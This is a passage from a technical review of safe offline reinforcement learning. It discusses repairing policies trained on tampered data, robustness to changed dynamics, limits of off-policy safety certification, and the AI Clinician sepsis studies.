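A simpler defence needs a small set of trips that the company trusts, perhaps because its own staff recorded them. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) trains a classifier to distinguish these from the rest of the log, then gives less weight to trips that look unlike the trusted ones. The company doesn't need to know how the data was altered. However, the method offers no certificate, and it will give less weight to genuine trips in conditions that the trusted set doesn't cover.

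### Removing records after training

If a company discovers tampering after training, the obvious remedy is to delete the affected records and train again. Jiang, Zhu and Kong (2026), in *Safe-RULE*, propose a faster repair for offline safe reinforcement learning. Their method starts from the damaged policy and continues training for 5,000 steps:

- On the clean records, the reward and cost critics train as usual.
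- On the tampered records, the method pushes estimated reward down towards a low value typical of the clean data, and estimated cost up past the limit plus a margin.
- The policy then trains on the corrected estimates. Moving away from the tampered behaviour gets more weight while that behaviour still looks safe.

Jiang and colleagues tested three kinds of tampering, each affecting either 5% or 15% of the data, on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. This gives 24 policies for each of four learning methods. The table shows how many had an average cost above 20, the strictest limit that DSRL uses for these tasks.

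| Method | Before Safe-RULE | After Safe-RULE |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 21 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| BEAR-Lag | 17 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| CPQ | 9 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| COptiDICE | 24 of 24 | 2 of 24 |

Cost fell in 80 of the 96 cases. It rose in 11, but never above 8.5. When the data had been tampered with to produce high cost, Safe-RULE also did better than ordinary further training on the clean records alone.

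Some of this improvement may come from the extra training correcting faults that the methods had even without tampering. CPQ's policies for the Ant robot earned rewards of about −3,000 before the repair and between 933 and 1,967 after it. But CPQ had failed in the same way on DSRL's untampered Ant log, with zero cost and a reward far below that of the worst recorded trip. Individual results also vary a lot. In one test on the Ant task, BCQ-Lag's cost was 123.9 with 5% of the data tampered and 5.1 with 15%.

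In states from the tampered records, the method steers the policy towards actions with a *high* estimated cost to move it away from the tampered behaviour. This looks risky because it could teach the van dangerous behaviour in states it also meets in ordinary driving. Only the training on clean records counteracts this effect.

Safe-RULE also needs a list of the tampered records, and identifying them may be the hardest part of the problem. Once the company has that list, full retraining is a realistic alternative. Retraining with CPQ took between two and five hours, compared with less than ten minutes for Safe-RULE. For a van that will drive on public roads, it is worth spending a few hours of computing to get a policy that never learned from the bad records. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the repaired policy may not fully match one trained on clean data.

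Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *UBA-ORL* that deletion can itself be abused, because a permitted request to delete records can make a policy worse even if it passed its checks beforehand. They call for audits before and after each deletion. Requiring contributors to withdraw either all of their data or none of it blocks the particular attack they studied.

### What would settle the question

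A certificate on cost may be within reach. The result behind the reward bound also has an upper half, which Liu, Cullen and colleagues don't apply to safety. Since cost is bounded and never negative, it should carry over as

C(tampered) ≤ e^ε × C(clean) + bδ,

where C is the expected cost and b is now the largest possible cost of an episode. The same ε that lets reward halve would let cost double, so guaranteeing a limit of 20 would require a policy that averages less than 10 on clean data. The bound would also apply to the average over random training runs, so the one policy that the company deploys could still exceed it. And someone would have to show that methods with a cost critic still learn well under the added noise, because the published experiments used algorithms without a cost limit.

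Tests of labelling error need to change one thing at a time. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* includes two useful designs. The first shifts the label that marks the unsafe moment of a trip by up to 15 time steps, as if a person had pressed a button too early or too late. The second gives a random 20% of trips the wrong safety label. The cost budget stays at the value chosen with clean labels, so retuning can't hide the effect of the errors. However, the errors in the second design are placed at random and mix missed dangers with false alarms.

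A fuller experiment would falsify the same number of labels in four ways: rewards only, false alarms only, missed dangers scattered over the log, and missed dangers all on one manoeuvre. Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as true ones, to measure how much of its performance comes from the choice of data. Setting every cost label to zero would similarly test how much of its safety comes from the data. If a policy trained this way still met its cost limit, its safety would come from the trips in the log, and labelling errors would hardly matter. A policy trained this way on DSRL's mixed logs seems unlikely to meet the limit, since policies that imitated every trip usually broke it.

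## Whether safety carries over to a changed environment

A policy trained on correct labels may still have to work in conditions that its data never recorded. Researchers disagree about how well a good safety record in the old conditions predicts safety in the new ones. Cautious driving leaves a margin, so a van that keeps 40 metres behind a lorry can lose some braking force and still stop in time. But offline methods keep a policy close to actions that suited the old conditions, and worn brakes or a heavier load may require different ones.

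Very few experiments test this directly, because doing so requires both changing the environment and measuring cost against a limit. DSRL measures cost but does not change the dynamics. Of four studies that changed the dynamics, three measured only reward. The fourth, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), also measured cost, but its policies kept learning after the change.

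Reward is a poor substitute for cost. A weak engine lowers a van's reward but may make the van safer, while weak brakes don't affect its reward until it hits something. A fall in reward shows that the policy has lost some control over the vehicle, but not whether anyone was hurt.

### Robots with faulty joints (reward only)

In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) tested policies on simulated robots with one leg (Hopper), two legs (HalfCheetah) and four legs (Ant). They compared three offline methods, trained on logs from expert controllers, with three standard online methods. The offline methods were BCQ; TD3+BC, which adds a penalty for departing from the logged action; and IQL, which estimates values without querying unlogged actions.

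To simulate a fault, they multiplied the torque at each joint by a factor that stayed fixed throughout the episode. The factors ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and from 0.5 to 1.5 for Ant. In one condition, they drew the factors at random. In the other, a search algorithm tried many combinations over 30 rounds and kept the one that reduced the policy's reward the most. The table gives the average reward of the three methods in each group, with 1,000 episodes per method and condition.

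| Robot | Training | No fault | Random faults | Worst fault found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Offline | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| Hopper | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
| HalfCheetah | Offline | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| HalfCheetah | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Ant | Offline | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| Ant | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

With random faults, the offline policies kept between 64% and 72% of their reward and the online ones between 67% and 83%, a modest difference. The difference was much larger under the worst faults on two of the robots, including HalfCheetah, where the offline policies kept 6% and the online ones 58%. On Hopper, both groups kept about 15%.

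The Hopper scores do give some information about safety, because the robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright. Standing still for a full episode of 1,000 steps would score about 1,000, so a score of 376 means that the robot usually fell long before the end. The Ant's score is harder to interpret, since a negative total could come from walking backwards or from wasted effort.

The damage also varied widely between faults, and the worst results matter more to a safety case than the mean. TD3+BC averaged 3,597 on a fault-free Hopper, with a standard deviation of only 93 between episodes. Random faults lowered the mean to 2,027 and raised the standard deviation to 1,394.

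Ayabe and colleagues attribute the weakness mainly to the offline setting itself, because a policy trained offline never observes what a distorted action does. Another of their experiments points at least as strongly to the data as the cause. They retrained the offline methods on logs from half-trained controllers, which cover a wider range of states and actions than expert logs. Under the worst faults, these policies had average rewards of 649 on Hopper, 3,281 on HalfCheetah and 1,711 on Ant, or 37%, 59% and 43% of their rewards without faults. On every robot, they kept at least as large a share of their reward as the online policies did. On Hopper and Ant, they also got higher rewards than the online policies under these faults.

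When there were no faults, however, policies trained on the wider logs collected only about half as much reward on HalfCheetah as those trained on expert logs. On the other two robots, they collected somewhat less than the expert-trained policies. A delivery company that records only its best drivers faces a similar tradeoff, because their trips are smooth and include few examples of getting out of trouble.

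Ayabe and colleagues tried unsuccessfully to add faults to the data. They altered the recorded actions in the expert logs and retrained the offline methods. With worst-case alterations, the average reward on a healthy Hopper fell from 2,533 to 454. But they left the recorded outcomes unchanged, so the outcomes no longer matched the actions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about data recorded on robots that really had faults.

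Ant is the only robot in the study with results at two fault sizes. Policies trained on expert data averaged 4,467 without a fault, 1,689 under the worst fault within 30%, and −1,280 under the worst within 50%, a further drop that testing only at 30% would not have shown.

### Learning to compensate for a fault (reward only)

A van whose brakes deliver 70% of the usual force needs 28 metres instead of 20 to stop from 60 km/h. The policy could compensate by pressing the pedal about 1.4 times as hard, if the pedal has enough travel left. But a method that stays close to the log may prevent this if no driver pressed that hard in the same situation.

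Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) state this as a formal condition in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*. If compensating for a fault requires actions further from the behaviour policy than the limit D(π‖π_β) ≤ ε allows, no method that enforces the limit can be expected to learn them from fault-free data. They accept that a log that already contains the compensating actions may be enough. The condition is close to a restatement of the problem, but it makes clear that the limit that protects a policy from bad guesses can also stop it from adapting.

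Their remedy is to train TD3+BC on the expert log, then drop the penalty for departing from the log and continue training for a million steps in simulation with injected faults. The fault probability was 50% for Hopper and 10% for the other two robots. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Each cell shows the score without a fault, then the score under newly generated worst-case faults.

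| Robot | Offline only | Further training, no faults | Further training, random faults | Further training, worst-case faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 111.1 / 13.7 | 88.5 / 16.7 | 102.5 / 57.4 | 84.3 / 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 96.6 / 12.1 | 92.7 / 41.0 | 93.7 / 51.7 | 89.7 / 55.3 |
| Ant | 119.9 / −21.0 | 127.7 / 32.9 | 134.2 / 56.2 | 130.0 / 91.6 |

Even further training without faults helped on HalfCheetah and Ant, though hardly at all on Hopper. Training on worst-case faults gave the best protection against them on all three robots, but on Hopper it lowered the score without faults by about a quarter. A schedule that raised the share of faults when the policy was improving, and lowered it otherwise, did better. After three million steps, Hopper scored 97.5 without faults and 81.5 under worst-case faults.

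These gains came from trial and error in the changed environment, which offline learning is meant to avoid. The policies typically got worse early in the further training before they recovered. That is harmless in a simulator, but a delivery company can't let a van relearn how to brake in traffic. The faults were also simple, since each stayed constant within an episode and only scaled the action. A real brake may also respond late, and the 2025 study doesn't cover delays.

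### Changed joints and bodies (reward only)

Qiao and colleagues tested an older method, IGDF, on altered robots to motivate DROCO, their method for combining a small target log with a larger source log. IGDF selects the source transitions most relevant to the target. They trained IGDF on expert logs from a normal Hopper and from one with a restricted range of joint movement, then restricted the test robot's joints by three increasing amounts.

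| Target data used | Loss of reward, small change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |
| One tenth | 56.2% | 77.3% | 86.5% |

The small change did more harm with a tenth of the target data than the medium change did with all of it. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the policy overfitting the small log. The mix of data may also have contributed, because they kept all the source data and the policy therefore learned mostly from a robot with restricted joints. Cutting both logs by the same proportion would have separated the two effects.

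They then compared DROCO with IGDF and with OTDF, another method that filters source data, on HalfCheetah. Slightly restricting the joints lowered DROCO's score by 19.3%, from 67.4 to 54.4, while the other two lost more than half. A small change in body shape lowered DROCO's score by 42.1%, OTDF's by 62.4% and IGDF's by 78.9%. A third test replaced each next state with the nearby one that the critic valued least. In its hardest version, DROCO lost 37.9%, OTDF 73.6% and IGDF 84.0%.

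Percentage losses can make a method with a low starting score look better than it is. DROCO scored 67.4 on the unchanged robot, well below OTDF's 79.6. But after the small change in body shape, the scores calculated from the percentage losses are about 39 for DROCO, 30 for OTDF and 10 for IGDF, so DROCO did perform best. The choice between DROCO and OTDF depends on whether performance under normal or changed conditions matters more.

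DROCO handled restricted joints better than a new body shape. The likely reason, according to Qiao and colleagues, is that its source data came from a robot with restricted joints. If they are right, data from an icy test track might prepare a van for icy roads but not for a heavy load.

### A study that measured cost

SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, starts from a cautious *prior policy* that comes from logged data or from a simulator with inaccurate dynamics. It then learns a better policy on the true system and returns to the prior policy whenever the safety budget is at risk.

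Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the van takes the proposed action and the prior policy drives from then on. If the total reaches the limit, the prior policy chooses the action instead. For example, with a limit of 20 and a cost so far of 9, SOOPER lets the van overtake if the estimated further cost is 8, but not if it is 12.

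The estimate comes from several neural networks that each predict what the system will do next. SOOPER adds a penalty to the cost wherever their predictions differ, so an unfamiliar manoeuvre has a high estimated cost until the algorithm has collected data near it. The new policy trains inside this learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the prior policy would have to take over. The new policy then receives only the reward that the prior policy could be relied on to earn, so training favours routes that are both faster and within budget. A bonus for unfamiliar states leads the new policy to collect informative data.

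Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this rule keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode of learning. The proof assumes that the prior policy meets the limit under every model in an initial uncertainty set, and that the true system belongs to that set. Together, these assumptions imply that the cautious prior policy is already safe in the true system. Experiments are needed to check whether they hold for a given simulator.

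In the main experiment on SOOPER, researchers trained a prior policy for each of five simulated tasks under altered dynamics. They then moved it to the true dynamics, where SOOPER and three other methods continued learning from it. They recorded the highest cost at any point in learning, usually estimating cost from 128 episodes and repeating each experiment five times. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks and earned at least about as much reward as any other method that did so.

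Testing on 128 episodes improves on the 20 per run used for most DSRL results. A van that collides on average once in 50 trips would probably complete 20 test trips without a collision, but it has a 92% chance of at least one collision in 128.

In another experiment, Wendl and colleagues recorded two million steps of a task from Safety Gym, a 2019 benchmark suite. In the task, a simulated robot drives to goals past hazards. They trained a pessimistic policy offline on this log, then continued learning in the same task. SOOPER again stayed within the limit and collected more reward than the other methods. The dynamics were the same in the data and the test, so the result is evidence about extrapolation, not about changed dynamics.

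The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without touching them. The prior policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. The real car, controlled at 60 decisions per second, added delays in its steering and in the cameras that tracked it. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and kept the average cost within the limit throughout.

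These results are the best evidence that safety can survive a change of dynamics, but they come from favourable conditions. Wendl and colleagues designed the prior policies to be pessimistic about the mismatch, so the results don't show that an ordinary offline policy would have stayed within the limit. SOOPER also monitored the running cost and learned from the new system, while the delivery company's policy would stay fixed after training. The car experiment tested only a single change, from a simulator to a real course, and didn't include changes partway through, such as tyre wear or a wet floor.

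### Changing the cost limit

When only the limit changes, a fixed policy's normalised cost simply rescales. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, supply the numbers to work this out. Their method, O3SRL, trains a separate policy for each limit. It gives each logged step the reward

r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ),

which charges the policy for any cost c above a small allowance per step. During training, O3SRL switches between five values of λ and shifts towards those under which the current policy scores badly, so a policy that breaks the limit meets heavier penalties. This avoids having to estimate each new policy's cost from the log.

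The table shows normalised costs calculated under tighter limits for the O3SRL policies trained for a limit of 40 on four Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks.

| Task | Cost per episode | At a limit of 40 | At 20 | At 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 28.4 | 0.71 | 1.42 | 5.7 |
| DroneRun | 17.6 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 3.5 |
| BallCircle | 25.6 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 5.1 |
| DroneCircle | 34.0 | 0.85 | 1.70 | 6.8 |

All four policies are safe at the limit they were made for, but three would break a limit of 20 and all four would break a limit of 5. Any method that uses its budget well will have this problem, because the closer a policy comes to its limit, the less room it leaves for a stricter one.

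Retraining for the new limit helps, but most methods still struggle to meet strict limits. Chemingui and colleagues compared nine methods on eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks at a limit of 5. Imitating only the trajectories that met the limit produced a safe policy on one of the eight. In DSRL's tests on this group of tasks, at limits of 10, 20 and 40, the same approach had an average normalised cost of 0.82, below the safety threshold of 1. Imitation errors add some cost of their own, and an error that adds 6 is enough to exceed a limit of 5 but small relative to a limit of 40.

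Three of the methods, CDT, CCAC and CAPS, accept a new cost limit without retraining. CCAC does this by giving the limit to its policy and critics as an input. With a limit of 5, CDT's average cost was within the limit on two of the eight tasks, CCAC's on four and CAPS's on six. O3SRL's average was within the limit on all eight, but on DroneRun one of its three runs must have exceeded it. The mean normalised cost there was 0.68 and the standard deviation was 1.18, which requires two runs at about zero and one at about twice the limit.

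Chemingui and colleagues also compared four methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks at a limit of 10. The table gives normalised costs.

| Task | O3SRL | CAPS | FISOR | CCAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 1.31 | 0.94 | 14.93 | 6.65 |
| PointCircle2 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 18.02 | 3.99 |
| Ant | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Hopper | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
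| Swimmer | 0.00 | 2.11 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Walker2d | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.92 | 5.20 |
| Tasks within the limit | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

FISOR never uses the cost limit κ in training, so the strict limit did not cause its high costs on the two circle tasks. Those costs were about 149 and 180 per episode, above even DSRL's loosest limit of 80. A method that aims for zero violations can still exceed a tighter limit if it misjudges which states are safe.

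O3SRL's success depended partly on the maximum value of λ, which a company with only logs would have trouble choosing. On DroneCircle with a cost limit of 5, its normalised cost was 0.23 when the maximum was 5 and 13.32 when it was 2. Chemingui and colleagues saw this difference when they ran the policies in the simulator.

### New tasks and working installations

There is less evidence on new tasks, and it too mostly concerns performance. Ayabe and colleagues cite work by Mediratta and colleagues in which offline methods often did poorly in unfamiliar environments, even after training on expert data. They also cite Park and colleagues, who argue that the main weakness of offline learning is how its policies generalise to states that first appear in deployment, more than how it estimates values. If that also holds for safe methods, a better cost critic would solve only part of the problem,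 because the policy could still choose poor actions on the streets around a new depot.

Industrial systems could in principle provide the best evidence, since conditions in a working plant change during normal operation. Chemingui and colleagues list control systems among the successes of offline reinforcement learning, and cite DeepThermal, which optimises combustion in thermal power units. A unit's fuel may change from month to month and its load from hour to hour. A long run without violations would therefore be stronger evidence than a simulator score, if the operators also recorded how far conditions moved from those in the training data.

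Safeguards make such a record harder to interpret. If a human operator overrules the controller whenever a temperature approaches its limit, a year without an incident is evidence about the controller and the operator together. Judging the controller alone requires knowing how often the operator stepped in and whether interventions became more frequent as conditions changed. Twenty interventions in the week after a change of fuel would suggest that the controller's safety had not carried over, whereas the same number spread evenly over the year would be reassuring.

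### Measuring cost against the size of the shift

A benchmark that reports cost as a function of the size of the shift would go a long way towards settling the disagreement. Consider two van policies with a limit of 20 and these average costs per trip:

| Loss of tyre grip | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 14 |
| 10% | 9 | 15 |
| 20% | 18 | 17 |
| 30% | 55 | 19 |

DSRL tests only the conditions in the first row, so it would rank A as the safer policy. But B stays within the limit when grip drops enough to make A dangerous. Published scores can't show whether an offline method produces policies like A or like B.

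Most of the parts for such a benchmark already exist. DSRL provides the logs and cost functions, Ayabe and colleagues have a method for generating random and worst-case faults, and Qiao and colleagues used graded changes to joints and bodies. Researchers could run policies already trained on DSRL in altered versions of the same simulators, without new training. They should vary one physical quantity at a time, such as friction, load, joint strength or delay, and report its value in physical units. The delivery company could then compare the results with its own brake tests.

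Researchers should report the cost of every training run separately, measured over enough episodes to catch rare accidents, and the smallest change at which each policy breaks the limit. For larger changes, they would also need to train a reference policy directly in the altered simulator. Otherwise they might fault a method for failing in conditions where no policy could have met the limit.

If the methods that do best without a shift also stay within the cost limit under the largest changes, existing DSRL rankings would be a reasonable guide to which methods to deploy. If the curves cross as they do for A and B, a low cost in the original simulator would be weak evidence of safety on a changed road, and engineers would have to test each policy under the changes they expect.

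## Whether logged data can show that a policy is safe

The delivery company has only its log, so it can't run its van policies under every expected change and count the violations. It has to rely on off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's safety cost from trips that other drivers made. Defenders of high-confidence testing consider this sufficient in principle, because the company can hold back part of the log, as in the Seldonian test, and use it to compute an upper bound on that cost that is wrong at most 5% of the time. Critics reply that the held-back trips are evidence only of what the old drivers did in the conditions they met.

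### How quickly matching trips run out

Suppose the new policy always takes the action that the drivers took with probability 0.9, so that it only removes their occasional deviations. A logged trip of 100 steps then has a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 38,000, of agreeing with the policy at every step. Importance sampling gives each matching trip a weight of about 38,000 and every other trip a weight of zero.

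With 10,000 test trips, there is a 77% chance that none matches, in which case the estimated cost is exactly zero however dangerous the policy is. The upper bound protects against this mistake only by rejecting nearly every policy. If a trip's cost is at most 100, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of about 46,000 to the estimate, far above the cost limit of 20. Reducing the margin to 10 would take about 200 billion trips.

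Other estimators reduce this variance but have drawbacks. Per-decision importance sampling weights the cost at each step only by the actions up to that step, so 35% of trips still count towards the estimated cost at step 10, but only 1 in 194 at step 50. Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of trips, which keeps the estimate within the range of recorded costs but biases it. *Fitted Q-evaluation* trains a critic for the new policy on the logged steps and needs no weights, but it relies on the critic's extrapolation wherever the policy goes outside the data.

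The company could also choose a policy that is easier to evaluate. If there are two choices at each step and the new policy takes the usual one with probability 0.95, the 10,000 trips are worth about 650 equally weighted trips, compared with less than one for the policy that never deviates from the usual choice.

### Two worlds with the same log

More data would eventually solve the variance problem, but not the problem of missing actions. In the earlier example, no driver ever overtook the tractor at the bend. Suppose two possible worlds differ only in what happens if a driver does. Overtaking there is harmless in world A, but in world B it always causes a collision with a cost of 1,000. The rest of the trip has a cost of 5 in both worlds.

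Since no driver overtook, each possible log has the same probability in both worlds, so any test based on the log passes a given policy equally often in both. A policy that always overtakes on the bend is safe in world A but crashes on every trip in world B. A test that passes this policy 90% of the time in world A also does so in world B, and a test that wrongly passes it at most 5% of the time in world B can pass it at most 5% of the time in world A. This holds for every estimator and for a log of any length.

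The company can still keep the expected cost low if the policy rarely overtakes, the action missing from the log. If the policy overtakes on a share q of trips, its expected cost is between 5 and 5 + 1,000q, so it meets a limit of 20 in both worlds when q is at most 1.5%. The company can estimate q from the log, provided the policy takes only well-recorded actions before it overtakes.

### Counting trips without a failure

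Even a company that can run the policy itself needs many trips to show that accidents are rare. If each trip independently has probability p of failure, the chance of n trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n such trips, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is close to 3/n because ln 0.05 is about −3.

| Trips without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
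|---|---|
| 10 (DexDICE's robot trials) | 26% |
| 20 (each trained policy in DSRL) | 14% |
| 128 (SOOPER's usual test) | 2.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trips without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure. Pooling DSRL's three training runs gives 60 episodes and an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate, but that bound applies to the average of the three policies. One policy could fail on 14% of trips if the other two never failed.

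The trips also have to be independent, but 30,000 trips in one dry month share the same weather. Logged trips can replace test trips only if they match the policy. At a rate of one match in 38,000, collecting 30,000 matches would take more than a billion logged trips.

### What a shift does to a certificate

All these bounds assume that deployed trips come from the same distribution as test trips. If they don't, the failure rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions of whole trips, since that distance is the largest possible change in the probability of any event.

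Suppose the company completes 30,000 trips on dry roads without a failure, which bounds the failure rate at 0.01%. In winter, 2% of trips are on ice and the rest are unchanged. The distance is then 0.02, and the failure rate could be just over 2%, about 200 times that bound.

Expected cost can rise by as much as the distance times the largest possible cost of a trip. If that largest cost is 1,000, a distance of 0.02 allows an increase of 20, which equals the whole limit. The shortcut policy that passed the Seldonian test with a bound of 16.9 had a largest cost of 100, so its certificate would still hold at a distance of up to 0.031. But small changes in the transition probabilities add up over a trip. If they change by 0.0001 at each of 300 steps, the distance for the whole trip can reach about 0.03. The company can't measure this distance from its log, because the log contains no deployed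 trips.

### Settings tuned in the simulator

Published results for offline methods often depend on information from outside the dataset. The policy learns only from the dataset, but researchers choose settings such as the strength of a penalty by running candidate policies in the simulator, as Liu and colleagues did for DSRL. Each run can reveal a danger that the dataset doesn't show, such as the effect of a low maximum λ in O3SRL.

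Choosing the best result also makes the chosen policy look safer than it is. Suppose 50 settings each produce a policy that crashes on 5% of trips. Each policy has a 36% chance of completing 20 test trips without a crash, so about 18 will appear crash-free. Testing the chosen policy again on new trips removes this bias. The company could instead divide its 5% error allowance among the 50 candidates. This raises the number of crash-free trips needed to show a crash rate of at most 1 in 10,000 from about 30,000 to 69,000.

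*Offline model selection* avoids the simulator. The company could split its log into three parts, train the candidates on the first, rank them on the second by fitted Q-evaluation of both reward and cost, and test only the top-ranked candidate on the third. Gaps in the log would still affect the ranking, and fitted Q-evaluation has settings of its own. The company could instead fix the settings on other tasks, as Haroon and Fleming did when they ran their method on five held-out Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with every setting frozen. It could tune a method on public benchmarks and then apply it unchanged to its own log, though the settings might not suit its vans.

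### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best doses are uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used offline reinforcement learning to learn dose recommendations from hospital records. Its problem has no separate safety cost because death counts as negative reward.

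The researchers trained on 80% of 17,083 intensive-care admissions from a Boston hospital. They grouped patients' measurements into 750 states and the doses of the two treatments into 25 combinations, with one decision every four hours. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. They estimated the transition probabilities by counting, left out transitions seen fewer than five times, and computed the best policy for the resulting model.

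They repeated this with 500 different groupings of the training data. They then used weighted importance sampling on the remaining 20% of admissions to compute a 95% lower bound on each policy's value. They kept the policy with the highest bound and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. Its estimated value there was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

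The policy was selected offline and then tested on separate data, which is more careful than tuning in a simulator. If each of 500 bounds has a 5% chance of being too high, about 25 will be, and choosing the highest bound makes it more likely to be one of those. Testing on a second set of hospitals protects against that error, but not against errors that affect both datasets.

The estimate also implies that adjusting two treatments would cut deaths by at least half. Without discounting, a value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 8%, and discounting makes the implied mortality even lower. Actual hospital mortality in the test data was 16.4%.

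### What the sepsis records could support

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had already shown how such estimates can mislead. The team, which included three of the AI Clinician's developers, trained a similar policy on records from the same Boston database, also with 750 states and 25 treatment choices, and randomly split the data into training and test sets 50 times.

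Each test set had 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had received exactly the treatments that the policy recommended. These patients also had unusually short stays, of 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

Komorowski and colleagues dealt with this by evaluating a softened policy, which takes the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. Every patient then has some weight, but often very little. If the 24 alternatives share the 1% equally, a patient's weight is divided by about 2,400 each time the logged action differs from the recommended one, other things being equal.

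In one comparison by Gottesman and colleagues, never giving either treatment seemed to be the best policy, because patients who received neither treatment were less ill and so died less often. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* (2022) likewise notes that clinicians rarely withhold treatment from critical patients. Under a policy that never treats, these patients' records therefore get weights close to zero, and most of the deaths drop out of the estimate.

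Unrecorded information can also make two different situations produce the same log. Suppose half the patients receive treatment and 40% of them die, while 10% of the others die. In the first situation, doctors treat the severely ill for reasons that the record omits, and 60% of those patients would die without treatment. In the second, all patients are equally ill and the treatment causes the extra deaths. Stopping treatment would raise total mortality from 25% to 35% in the first situation and lower it to 10% in the second. Gottesman and colleagues state that no statistical test can establish that the records contain every factor that affects both treatment and outcome, so someone with clinical knowledge has to judge whether they do.

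They also compared actual doses with recommended ones. Mortality was lowest where the two agreed, as in the AI Clinician results, but the same pattern appeared for random recommendations and for never treating. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, and most recommended doses were so small that the gap between the two mainly reflected the dose given. A model-based estimate didn't help either, because it valued their policy at about 70, when a policy under which nobody died would have scored about 50.

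Jeter (2019) complained in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that researchers had relatively little oversight because such work was complex and its datasets were large. Komorowski and colleagues published a more detailed account of their system the same year in *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

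### Evidence since the AI Clinician

Later work found another problem in how researchers prepare the records. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 and found that 43 used data resampled into regular time intervals, often by averaging over blocks of several hours.

Suppose a patient's glucose rises at 9:00 and a nurse increases the insulin at 9:10. If the records are grouped into blocks from 4:00 to 8:00 and from 8:00 to 12:00, researchers usually pair each action with measurements from the previous block. The increase then appears to follow a normal reading and precede the high one, as if insulin had raised the glucose. In intensive-care records, Frost and colleagues found this reversal in over 70% of the pairs of measurements and adjustments that fell within the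 same block.

They then trained policies on data from 30 simulated patients with diabetes and ran them in the simulator. Every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the controller that had produced the data. Yet on data in two-hour or four-hour blocks, fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. Testing on held-out data can't reveal such an error, because the held-out data has the same distortion.

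In this experiment, off-policy evaluation gave reasonably accurate predictions on data with the original timing, so it can work when the data represent the system faithfully. The simulated setting was favourable, however, because the decision times were random and unrelated to the patient's condition, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse.

In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) obtained their best and most stable results with time steps of one or two hours instead of the conventional four. The effect of step size varied with the learning set-up.

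Tests on patients remain rare. Only three of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed included a prospective human trial, and 45 relied entirely on past records. *From Protocols to Phenotypes* (2026) reports that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) advises treating the output of most such algorithms as hypotheses, partly because the records rarely contain every factor behind a doctor's decision.

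### The defenders' replies

The two-worlds example rules out only safety certificates based on no assumptions about unseen actions. Engineers can state such an assumption explicitly, as they do when they specify an uncertainty set. For instance, they might assume that the cost of braking changes by at most 2 for each extra 1 m/s² of deceleration. If braking at 5 m/s² has a known cost of 4, then braking at 6 m/s² has a cost of at most 6, even if no driver in the data braked that hard.

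Some assumptions are also much safer when software, rather than a doctor, chose the logged actions. If a software controller recorded its inputs and action probabilities, no hidden factor influenced its choices, and the importance weights are exact. The sepsis records include neither the doctors' full inputs nor their action probabilities, so the failure of off-policy evaluation on those records is weaker evidence against using it in a well-instrumented van or factory.

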